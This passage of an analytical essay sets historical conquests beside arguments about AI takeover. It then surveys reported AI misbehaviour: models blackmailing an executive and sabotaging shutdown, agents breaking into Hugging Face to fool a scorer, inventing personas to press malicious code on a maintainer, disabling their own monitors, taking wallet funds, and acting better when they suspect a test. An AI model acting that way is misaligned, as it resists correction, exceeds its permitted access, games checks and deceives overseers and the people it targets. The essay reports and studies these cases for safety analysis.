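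In *Power over Peoples*, Daniel Headrick (2010) gives technology more weight, but argues that an advantage in one environment may be useless in another. In tropical Africa, disease killed Europeans, and they conquered little of the interior until they had quinine and steamboats. In Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River after 1598, and stayed independent until the 1880s. But the Mapuche had decades to learn, far longer than the two years the Aztecs had. An opponent that thought much faster than we do might leave us even less time than the Aztecs had.

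The conquerors wanted gold, land and people to work for them. Winter's *Conquest* discusses a 1542 account by Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Dominican priest who described massacres in Cuba, Mexico and Peru. He also campaigned for laws to protect native people. The Spanish crown passed some that year, but colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them. The conquerors' need for labour and tribute should have restrained them more effectively than the law. According to *Stranger danger* (Hickman and Boatright, 2017), the native population of the Americas still fell by up to 90 per cent, mostly because of diseases that the Spaniards had no wish to spread. An AI that could replace its workers with machines wouldn't have the conquerors' economic reason to keep people alive.

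### How large a lead did the conquerors need?

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an attacker can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, he cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

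None of the three men had an overwhelming lead in technology. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Spaniards and Portuguese had picked up from earlier conquests. An AI might therefore need only to be as far ahead of its opponents in cunning as Cortés was, without miraculous weapons or the power to persuade anybody of anything.

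Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and that losing 90 per cent of its people would reduce a society's strength by no more than about 90 per cent. By his figures, a small force could conquer a region 10,000 times its size, so the ratio would still be 1,000 to one after allowing for disease. His critics think a society that has lost nine people in ten can hardly organise anything, and so loses far more than nine tenths of its strength. They have a point, but the population took most of a century to fall by 90 per cent. When Tenochtitlan was conquered, its people had been through one terrible epidemic but far less than the full decline.

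The local allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's ratio. By his own account, about 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native, or about 49 local fighters for every Spaniard. Cortés led a small faction in a war between large ones. Tlaxcala had fought him before joining him, and might have destroyed his force if it had kept fighting.

An AI could find allies in the same way, among people who thought they were using it against their enemies. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers then turn out to be in charge. So the conquest of Mexico is poor evidence that a few hundred clever strangers can defeat millions of people on their own, but much better evidence that they can take over by exploiting a conflict among those people. An extraterrestrial civilisation with an overwhelming lead wouldn't need local allies.

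### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had the same ancestors as the Māori but had lived apart from them for centuries. They numbered about 1,700 and followed an old law against killing people. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived on a European ship. They had been fighting other tribes at home and wanted somewhere safer to live. They had muskets, which Māori had been buying from European traders for only a few decades.

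The Moriori held a council. Some younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping the law, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers killed between 200 and 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By the early 1860s only about a hundred were left.

The Moriori case counts against the idea that a harmless society will be safe. The Moriori threatened nobody, offered to share, and were closely related to the invaders. The Māori wanted the land itself, so they had little to gain from sharing it. Nothing on the islands restrained them, and their enslavement of the Moriori ended only when a colonial magistrate intervened in 1863. In 1870 a colonial court recognised the conquest and awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to the conquerors. Property law can outlast a people's ability to defend itself, as Hanson hopes, but in this case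 it protected the conquerors.

### Deference in Asia

According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, the political scientist J.C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority when they built their early empires, between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. They controlled the seas largely by default, because the great Asian powers were based on land and cared little about maritime trade. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states.

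Afonso conquered ports, and the large inland empires mostly let him keep them. Europeans did not try to conquer Japan, where HistoryNet suggests that only the greatest European commanders of the day, with their full armies, would have had any chance in the decisive battles of 1575 and 1600.

The Europeans' good manners give us no reassurance about how superior agents would behave. The Europeans were restrained because they were weak, and they dropped that restraint once they were stronger. Britain had long traded in China on Chinese terms, but it fought the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 to change them.

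The Mughal Empire is a better test, since it was far stronger on land than any European company in India. In 1686 the English East India Company went to war with it and lost badly. The emperor Aurangzeb made the Company apologise and pay a fine, then let it go on trading. He gained customs revenue from its trade and had no reason to think a few merchants could threaten his empire.

In 1757, fifty years after Aurangzeb's death, the Company's commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, whose army chief had agreed to change sides. Taxes from Bengal helped pay for further conquests, and by the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any Indian state. Sharman's critics say he underrates such advantages as well as the Company's command of the sea, which helped it defeat the southern kingdom of Mysore.

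Aurangzeb's leniency shows that a stronger party can leave a weaker one alone because the weaker one is useful and seems unimportant. But it also supports the argument for striking first, because the party he spared later took over much of his former empire. A stronger party that expected the weaker one to catch up would have no reason to repeat his choice.

### Perry in Japan

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy steamed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships that the Japanese couldn't match. He wanted coal and supplies for American ships, decent treatment for shipwrecked sailors, and trade. He delivered a letter from the president, promised to return for an answer, and came back the next year with a larger fleet. Japan agreed to open two ports. A second treaty, in 1858, opened more ports to trade, limited the tariffs Japan could charge, and put Americans in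 Japan under American law.

Perry's orders allowed him to use force only in self-defence, partly because the president could not declare war without Congress. The United States could also get most of what it wanted by threatening Japan, while conquest would have been enormously expensive. Japan had about 30 million people, a well-organised government and a large warrior class, and it lay across the Pacific.

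Japanese officials also knew what had happened to China in the Opium War, so they had the kind of experience that Kokotajlo thinks the Aztecs and Incas lacked. Japan gave way, gained time and industrialised. It defeated Russia in 1905 and recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911. In 1941, 88 years after Perry's arrival, it attacked the United States.

Whether similar restraints would hold back another kind of agent depends on what it wants and where it is. An AI running in data centres on Earth has no ocean to cross, and no legislature has to approve its plans. Distance would restrain extraterrestrials much more, unless they were already here. Threats work only when the weaker party can hand over what the stronger one wants, as Japan could by opening its ports. The Moriori couldn't have given up their islands and stayed on them.

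### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It used two against Japan at the start of this period, but then let the Soviet Union, a hostile rival, catch up. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a civilisation able to destroy another will do so.

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

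The government refused partly because an attack might not have worked. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. American intelligence also thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, so the government seemed to have more time than it did.

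The other reason was moral and political. President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, and a secret review of strategy in 1950 described a surprise attack as repugnant to many Americans. We can't tell how much these scruples would have mattered if American leaders had expected to win with few losses.

The practical restraints wouldn't stop an agent with an overwhelming lead. The United States had a monopoly only on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union still had the larger army in Europe. The agent this argument imagines would be ahead in nearly everything, and would probably forecast its rivals' progress better than the Americans did. The moral restraint might still stop it, but only if it had similar values.

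*MAD with Aliens?* (2013) compares the fear of other civilisations to Cold War arguments, and claims that even an irrationally aggressive civilisation could probably be deterred. Deterrence worked between the superpowers once each could destroy much of the other, but a much weaker side may have nothing to threaten the stronger one with.

### Peoples whom states leave alone

The Sentinelese, who number perhaps 50 to 200, live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal and hunt with bows. India claims the island and could easily occupy it, but it forbids outsiders to go near and ended its attempts at friendly contact in the 1990s. When islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India didn't punish them or recover his body.

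The island covers about 60 square kilometres, or one part in 55,000 of India's land. That is a far larger share than the one part in two billion of the Sun's light that would keep the Earth lit. So Christiano's claim that many minds would make a small sacrifice for weaker creatures has at least one real example, and the people who benefit have nothing to offer in return.

The Sentinelese are also the exception among their neighbours. The Great Andamanese, who lived on larger and more useful islands nearby, numbered several thousand when the British set up a penal colony there in 1858. Disease and violence reduced them to a few dozen. India adopted its present policy after officials had learned from these losses how much harm contact can do.

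Brazil has followed a similar policy towards isolated peoples in the Amazon since 1987, but ranchers, loggers and miners don't always respect it. In 2022 officials found the body of a man who had lived alone in the forest for about 26 years, after settlers who wanted the land killed the rest of his people. A more advanced civilisation could likewise have a kind policy that some of its members ignored.

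Sympathy, law and the low value of the land restrain India and Brazil. Low value would restrain an AI only if it had no better use for what we occupy. Sympathy might restrain it if training gave it something like the human kind, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect that of extraterrestrials.

### How far can these cases be generalised?

People remember Cortés because his story is extraordinary. A few famous disasters can show that contact between technologically unequal societies sometimes ends in conquest, but not how often. To find that out, we would need a list of all such contacts, including the uneventful ones. European traders on the coast of West Africa, for example, spent centuries paying local rulers for permission to keep their forts.

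The records are biased. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native people as childlike. These writers also had reason to exaggerate Spanish daring and leave out Spain's native allies. Peoples who disappeared before anyone wrote about them may be missing from the records, which would make contact look safer than it was.

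The other difficulty is that both sides were always human, and more cases wouldn't change that. Cortés could make an alliance with Tlaxcala because both sides understood revenge, promises and tribute. Greed and a desire for glory drove the conquerors, and some of their countrymen objected out of pity and shame. An alien or an AI might have none of these motives, or might have others that we have never encountered.

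The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has made the fullest criticism of using such history to predict what extraterrestrials would do. In Wired's *Q&A* (2012), she rejects both the standard story of Columbus or Cortés, in which native Americans lost because their civilisation was inferior, and the inference that we would lose to a superior one. Restall's account supports her on the history, since disease and local rivalries explain much of the outcome. But the correction isn't very comforting, because a people can suffer a catastrophe without being inferior to anyone.

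Hickman and Boatright accuse Denning of being too cheerful about contact. They say she notes that valuable hybrid societies grew out of these encounters, and they reply that peoples such as the Guanches of the Canary Islands aren't here to dispute it. The Guanches' language and society are gone, though people with Guanche ancestors are still alive. Hickman and Boatright list human and animal encounters that ended badly, including the Polynesian settlers of New Zealand wiping out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds. They were looking for tragedies, so their list can't be used to estimate how common tragedies are.

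They acknowledge other limits. Their list contains no meeting between two unrelated species that both have human-level intelligence, which is the case that matters. All their examples come from Earth, where life may be unusually aggressive, and all involve physical contact, whereas the likeliest first contact is a radio signal. For a signal, a better comparison might be how later societies learned from the ancient Greeks and the Maya at a distance, with no risk of catching diseases such as smallpox. Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley explore this comparison in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015).

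Denning (2006), in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, also objects to long chains of inference. Her example is the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 reasoned from dark spots on Jupiter to clouds, then to rain, plants, animals, and finally intelligent beings with houses, war, commerce and telescopes. She finds that scientists who search for alien signals tend to rely on a single human culture rather than compare many, and to look for general laws where historians see particular circumstances. She argues that technology did not uniformly become more complex even on Earth, since many societies with the same intellectual abilities used simple tools until outsiders forced them to change.

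In *The History of Contact on Earth*, Denning (2010) asks whether episodes of contact are a source of data or only illustrations for rhetorical emphasis, but she doesn't conclude that the past is useless. Such episodes can partly serve as data when the claim is modest. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, so the Moriori case refutes "peaceful people are safe" and the Sentinelese case refutes "the strong always take what they can". Neither case lets us estimate how likely a non-human agent is to act in a given way.

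### Caballero's estimate

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tries to produce that probability anyway. He assumes that aliens are as likely to invade us as we would be to invade them once we could travel to nearby stars. He counts invasions between 1915 and 2022 and finds 51 countries that invaded another. For each, he multiplies its share of all the invasions by its share of the world's military spending. He then adds up the results and divides by 195, the number of countries:

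$$\frac{1}{195}\sum_i (\text{share of invasions}_i \times \text{share of spending}_i) \approx 0.026\%$$

The United States, with 14 of the 158 invasions and 38 per cent of the spending, accounts for about two thirds of the sum. Caballero takes the result as the probability that humanity today would invade another civilisation, and uses a slightly higher figure in the remaining steps.

| Step | Caballero's figure |
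|---|---|
| Chance that humanity would invade, upper limit | 0.028% |
| The same chance in about 260 years, if it falls by 1.15% a year | 0.0014% |
| Civilisations in our galaxy, upper limit | 15,785 |
| Hostile civilisations in our galaxy | 0.22 |
| Potentially habitable planets in our galaxy, minimum | 40 billion |
| Chance that a planet we message has a hostile civilisation | 0.0000000552% |

He expects humanity to reach a power use of $10^{16}$ watts in 260 years if it keeps growing at the present rate of 2.24 per cent a year. Invasions have become less frequent by 1.15 per cent a year over about fifty years. He concludes that we could message 18,000 planets before the risk matched the yearly chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth.

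The last row contains a mistake. Multiplying the figures above it gives a chance a hundred times smaller, apparently because the calculation used 0.0014 instead of 0.0014 per cent. Correcting this would raise the permitted number of messages to about 1.8 million.

The first step is much weaker, because 0.026 per cent doesn't measure how often countries invade each other. Shares of invasions always add up to 100 per cent, so the answer would be the same if every country had invaded ten times as often. Dividing by the number of countries is just as arbitrary, since adding 195 countries with no armies would halve the estimated danger from the others.

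The same data can give a very different result. Since 51 of 195 countries invaded another, we could count about 26 per cent of societies as invaders. If the same share of 15,785 civilisations were hostile, there would be about 4,100 hostile ones, or about 200 after the same allowance for progress, compared with Caballero's 0.22. Neither estimate is very reliable, because countries that invade their neighbours aren't a sample of species that cross interstellar space.

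Caballero's forecast also projects a fifty-year decline in invasions over 260 years. Denning warned against this kind of extrapolation in 2006, writing that "the graph is not the mechanism". Countries may invade less now because they trade, because they fear nuclear retaliation, or because their citizens have come to dislike conquest. Trade restrains a country only when the other side has something to sell, and fear of retaliation does so only when the other side can hit back. If trade and fear of retaliation caused the decline, we could infer almost nothing from it about how a civilisation would treat a much weaker one.

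## What do today's AI systems do with an advantage over others?

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation hundreds of times and count what it does, whereas historians can't rerun the conquest of Mexico. They have tested models in invented emergencies, where a model can save itself by harming someone, and in games against a weaker player. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) also attacked real outside organisations during tests. People could switch all of these systems off, so none of them was a superior agent. Their behaviour still bears on premise 3, because it gives us some idea of when an AI uses an advantage and why.

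### Blackmail and off switches

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from Anthropic and other developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The experimenters had left the models few milder options, so the result is little evidence of how often models would face such a situation in practice. Lynch and colleagues knew of no case of such behaviour in ordinary use.

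Tests of whether models resist shutdown are harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 simple maths problems and warned it partway through that its computer would shut down. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 was mostly trying to finish the problems, as its instructions required. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models, and some of them, including xAI's Grok 4, still interfered at least some of the time. Unclear instructions therefore explain much, but not all, of this behaviour. Omohundro's chess robot would also resist shutdown so that it could keep pursuing its goal, but he didn't expect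 an extra sentence of instructions to prevent this.

### Games against weaker players

In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play this game in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024). The version based on GPT-4 usually gave away about half, which is more than most people give. But nobody had told it to make money for itself, and it had no use for the money.

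Models bargain much harder when somebody tells them to win. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which several models compete to sell snacks from vending machines and are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balances. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. When one of them ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at markups of up to 75 per cent. It also promised a customer a refund but kept the money.

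Military simulations have produced more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. This fits the theory that an agent with no future to protect has less reason to hold back.

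The models received these crises only as text, and much of the writing on nuclear strategy they were trained on consists of threats. Similar models can act generously in one game and ruthlessly in another, so the results probably depend on the instructions and the setting at least as much as on any lasting goal the model has.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest real incident began as a test of hacking skill. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a practice target. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mainly blames an internal research model,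 comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the researcher who estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill. The three spent six days at OpenAI and obtained the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the models write out before acting.

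Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve by the permitted route. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are like this, because it's often hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise without solving it. They held these answers back because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. So they began a huge joint effort to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

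OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

Early reports had a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that this mattered too, but usually less. They had an AI sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had several:

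| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check this sorting carefully.

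The agents also had advantages over one another, because some had far more of their computing budget left. The agents coordinating the work sent recruiters to find others that had nearly run out. The recruiters urged these agents to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results. One recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose, while hundreds of others would benefit.

At least one agent with a very large budget also agreed to sacrifice its run, which makes this look less like exploitation. Most agents shared their discoveries freely, and very few asked for anything in return. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs cooperating with each other against people, and these agents did so within hours, without planning it beforehand. But about 95 per cent of them were copies of one model, so the incident is weak evidence about AIs that belong to rival companies.

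### Power, a score or a faulty test?

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like power-seeking. Two thirds of those in the table aimed to get infrastructure or credentials, often without a planned use for them, and one reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. By 13 July, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, although Wijk and colleagues don't know whether the agents used it.

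But the agents mostly sought access to improve their scores. One of the main organising agents seems to have stopped targeting Hugging Face because it found no link to its exercise, though it may have run out of budget. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, one decided to wait for the service to recover, and another told its peers that a password no longer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

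On a small scale, this is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. A narrow goal was enough to give the agents a reason to break into Hugging Face's computers, but it didn't lead them to seek control of everything. The incident therefore supports Thorstad's Goal Pursuit much better than his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

The agents had been told to use only the permitted flaw, so their instructions can't explain the attack. Many acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". But messages from other agents may have acted as instructions too, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations.

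The faulty exercises explain why so many agents looked for another way to succeed, but not why over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Most students given an impossible exam question would complain or leave it blank, and few would break into another school to find out how the examiner marks.

A more basic explanation is that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's September 2026 hypothesis that when a scorer fails to detect cheating, it gives the cheat full marks, and training then makes the model more likely to cheat again. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack, and concluded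 that alignment had failed as much as security.

If Bengio is right, the incident is a small example of how training on many tasks teaches an AI a general habit of grabbing whatever helps, a process Amodei considered too vague to count as proof. Nobody has established that Bengio is right. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave the causes in training out of the inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for any full investigation include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

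### Deceiving people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

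In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real harm.

The agent had more time than the volunteer and could pretend to be more people, and it used both advantages. AISI thinks the agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to finish the exercise. A flaw in the test was again partly responsible, because a mistake in some prompts led agents to believe the exercise couldn't be solved within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

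AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI adds that the prompt specified which networks were in scope and named several systems that weren't. AISI admits that it hadn't specifically told the agents not to manipulate people, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

In September AISI published the results of a fully simulated follow-up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

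Those percentages combine willingness and ability:

$$P(\text{completed attack}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

A model that attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those attempts would score 6 per cent. If its successor attempted attacks just as often but nearly always succeeded, it would score almost 30 per cent despite being no more willing to attack. Greater ability is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also took part in unsanctioned activity more often than the older models.

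### Reports since October

More cases have come to light since then. In mid-October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two of the four critical. All four dated from June, according to Financiarul. In one of the critical cases, a model looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't tell its testers what it had done.

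In another of the June cases, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it on something it needed for its task. The model considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the details were public, that somebody might steal the money anyway, and that the owner had presumably abandoned it. Colonists have used similar arguments to justify taking land. The model could have looked for another way to finish its task or given up, but it took the money without giving the owner a chance to object.

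A model that OpenAI had kept off the internet found a way to connect. It kept developing the method after it had another way to get the answer, and even after the task was over. This is evidence against the view that agents take only what they need.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from early October for which OpenAI admits it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. One agent had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat system and took this as a reason to switch off security alerts, which could be an overly literal reading of its instructions. The other removed its own monitor while copying some code and then denied having done so.

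Nobody outside the companies can say how common such behaviour is. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, gives an idea of how much there is to investigate, but we can't tell from the total how many incidents were serious or involved a model going against its instructions.

### Evidence of restraint

Most runs pass without trouble. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents took no unsanctioned action against anyone outside the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (July 2026) reported AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking exercises by doing something out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

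Five of the seven models in AISI's incident never misbehaved, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs, about the rate for Mythos 5 (nine of 43), would still get through nine runs without misbehaving about 13 per cent of the time ($0.8^9$). This calculation assumes that runs are independent, and Mythos 5's weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

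A few agents in the Hugging Face attack held back on moral grounds. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another gained the ability to reboot or delete some of Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it, but continued the attack. When an agent asked its peers whether it could email a real researcher to get access to some data, one vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the agent obeyed.

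Such cases were rare. Wijk and colleagues also searched the records for agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking in AISI's simulation, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that a human probably hadn't written the reply. A person might have said no, so the simulation may make Astra look more dangerous than it would be under supervision. But many companies want agents so that nobody has to answer such questions.

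OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. It bases this on a set of alignment evaluations and also mentions a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks. AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Astra could behave better than its predecessor in everyday work and worse in difficult hacking exercises. The rare bad cases matter more than the average for an argument about catastrophic harm.

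Developers have rated the overall risk as low. In a 2025 report on sabotage, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 to be very low, though not negligible. Opus 4 was one of the models that chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, but Anthropic also considered the model's abilities and the safeguards around it when rating the risk.

METR reached a similar conclusion about agents that four leading companies were using internally in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside their developers' control, but couldn't have protected those operations well against attempts to shut them down. Another summary, BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, adds that the agents didn't appear to pursue power over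 the long term. METR did this work before the attack on Hugging Face.

### From weak systems to strong ones

An AI that leaves people alone today may do so because it has decent values, or because it would lose a conflict. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a much more powerful system would behave.

If today's AIs were waiting for a better moment to revolt, as Karnofsky imagines, we might expect their written reasoning to show concern about what people would notice. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often thought about getting past automatic security checks but hardly ever about hiding from humans. About 7 per cent falsified parts of their own records, and where they explained why, they wanted to trick the scorer. This is weak evidence against a secret plan, since the agents may have kept one out of their reasoning. The findings also rely on GPT-5.6 Sol,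 which read most of the records for the investigators and tended to take the agents' side. Another copy of that model had joined in the attack.

Models may also behave differently when they think somebody is testing them. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that he was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. If a model takes a situation to be real in a fraction $q$ of runs, the rate that testers observe is

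$$r = q\,r_{\text{real}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{test}}$$

A model with those two rates that recognised nine tests in ten as tests would blackmail somebody in about 11 per cent of runs, so its testers would underestimate the danger by a factor of five. Anthropic found almost no blackmail when it gave a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same kind of test, but that model also recognised tests unusually often.

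An agent might also make the opposite mistake and take real people for characters in an exercise. It might then do things to them that it would otherwise refuse to do, as in Amodei's example of an AI that believes it is in a video game. AISI can't tell how far its agents believed that the volunteer and the other people they targeted were fictional. If that belief explains what the agents did, they may have been less callous than they looked, but the same mistake would be very dangerous in an AI with real power.

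More capable systems won't necessarily behave worse. They will be able to solve honestly some exercises that today's agents cheat on, and developers are learning from the incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. But a stronger agent will also have more ways to get past any obstacle to a good score. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had taken over a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed, though the network had no human defenders.

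All of these agents had small advantages, such as a secret, a stolen password or more time than a volunteer. Researchers can't easily find out what the same models would do with an overwhelming advantage. They can tell a model in a simulation that it controls the world's power stations, but a model capable of running them would probably detect the simulation, so its behaviour might not show what it would do with real control.
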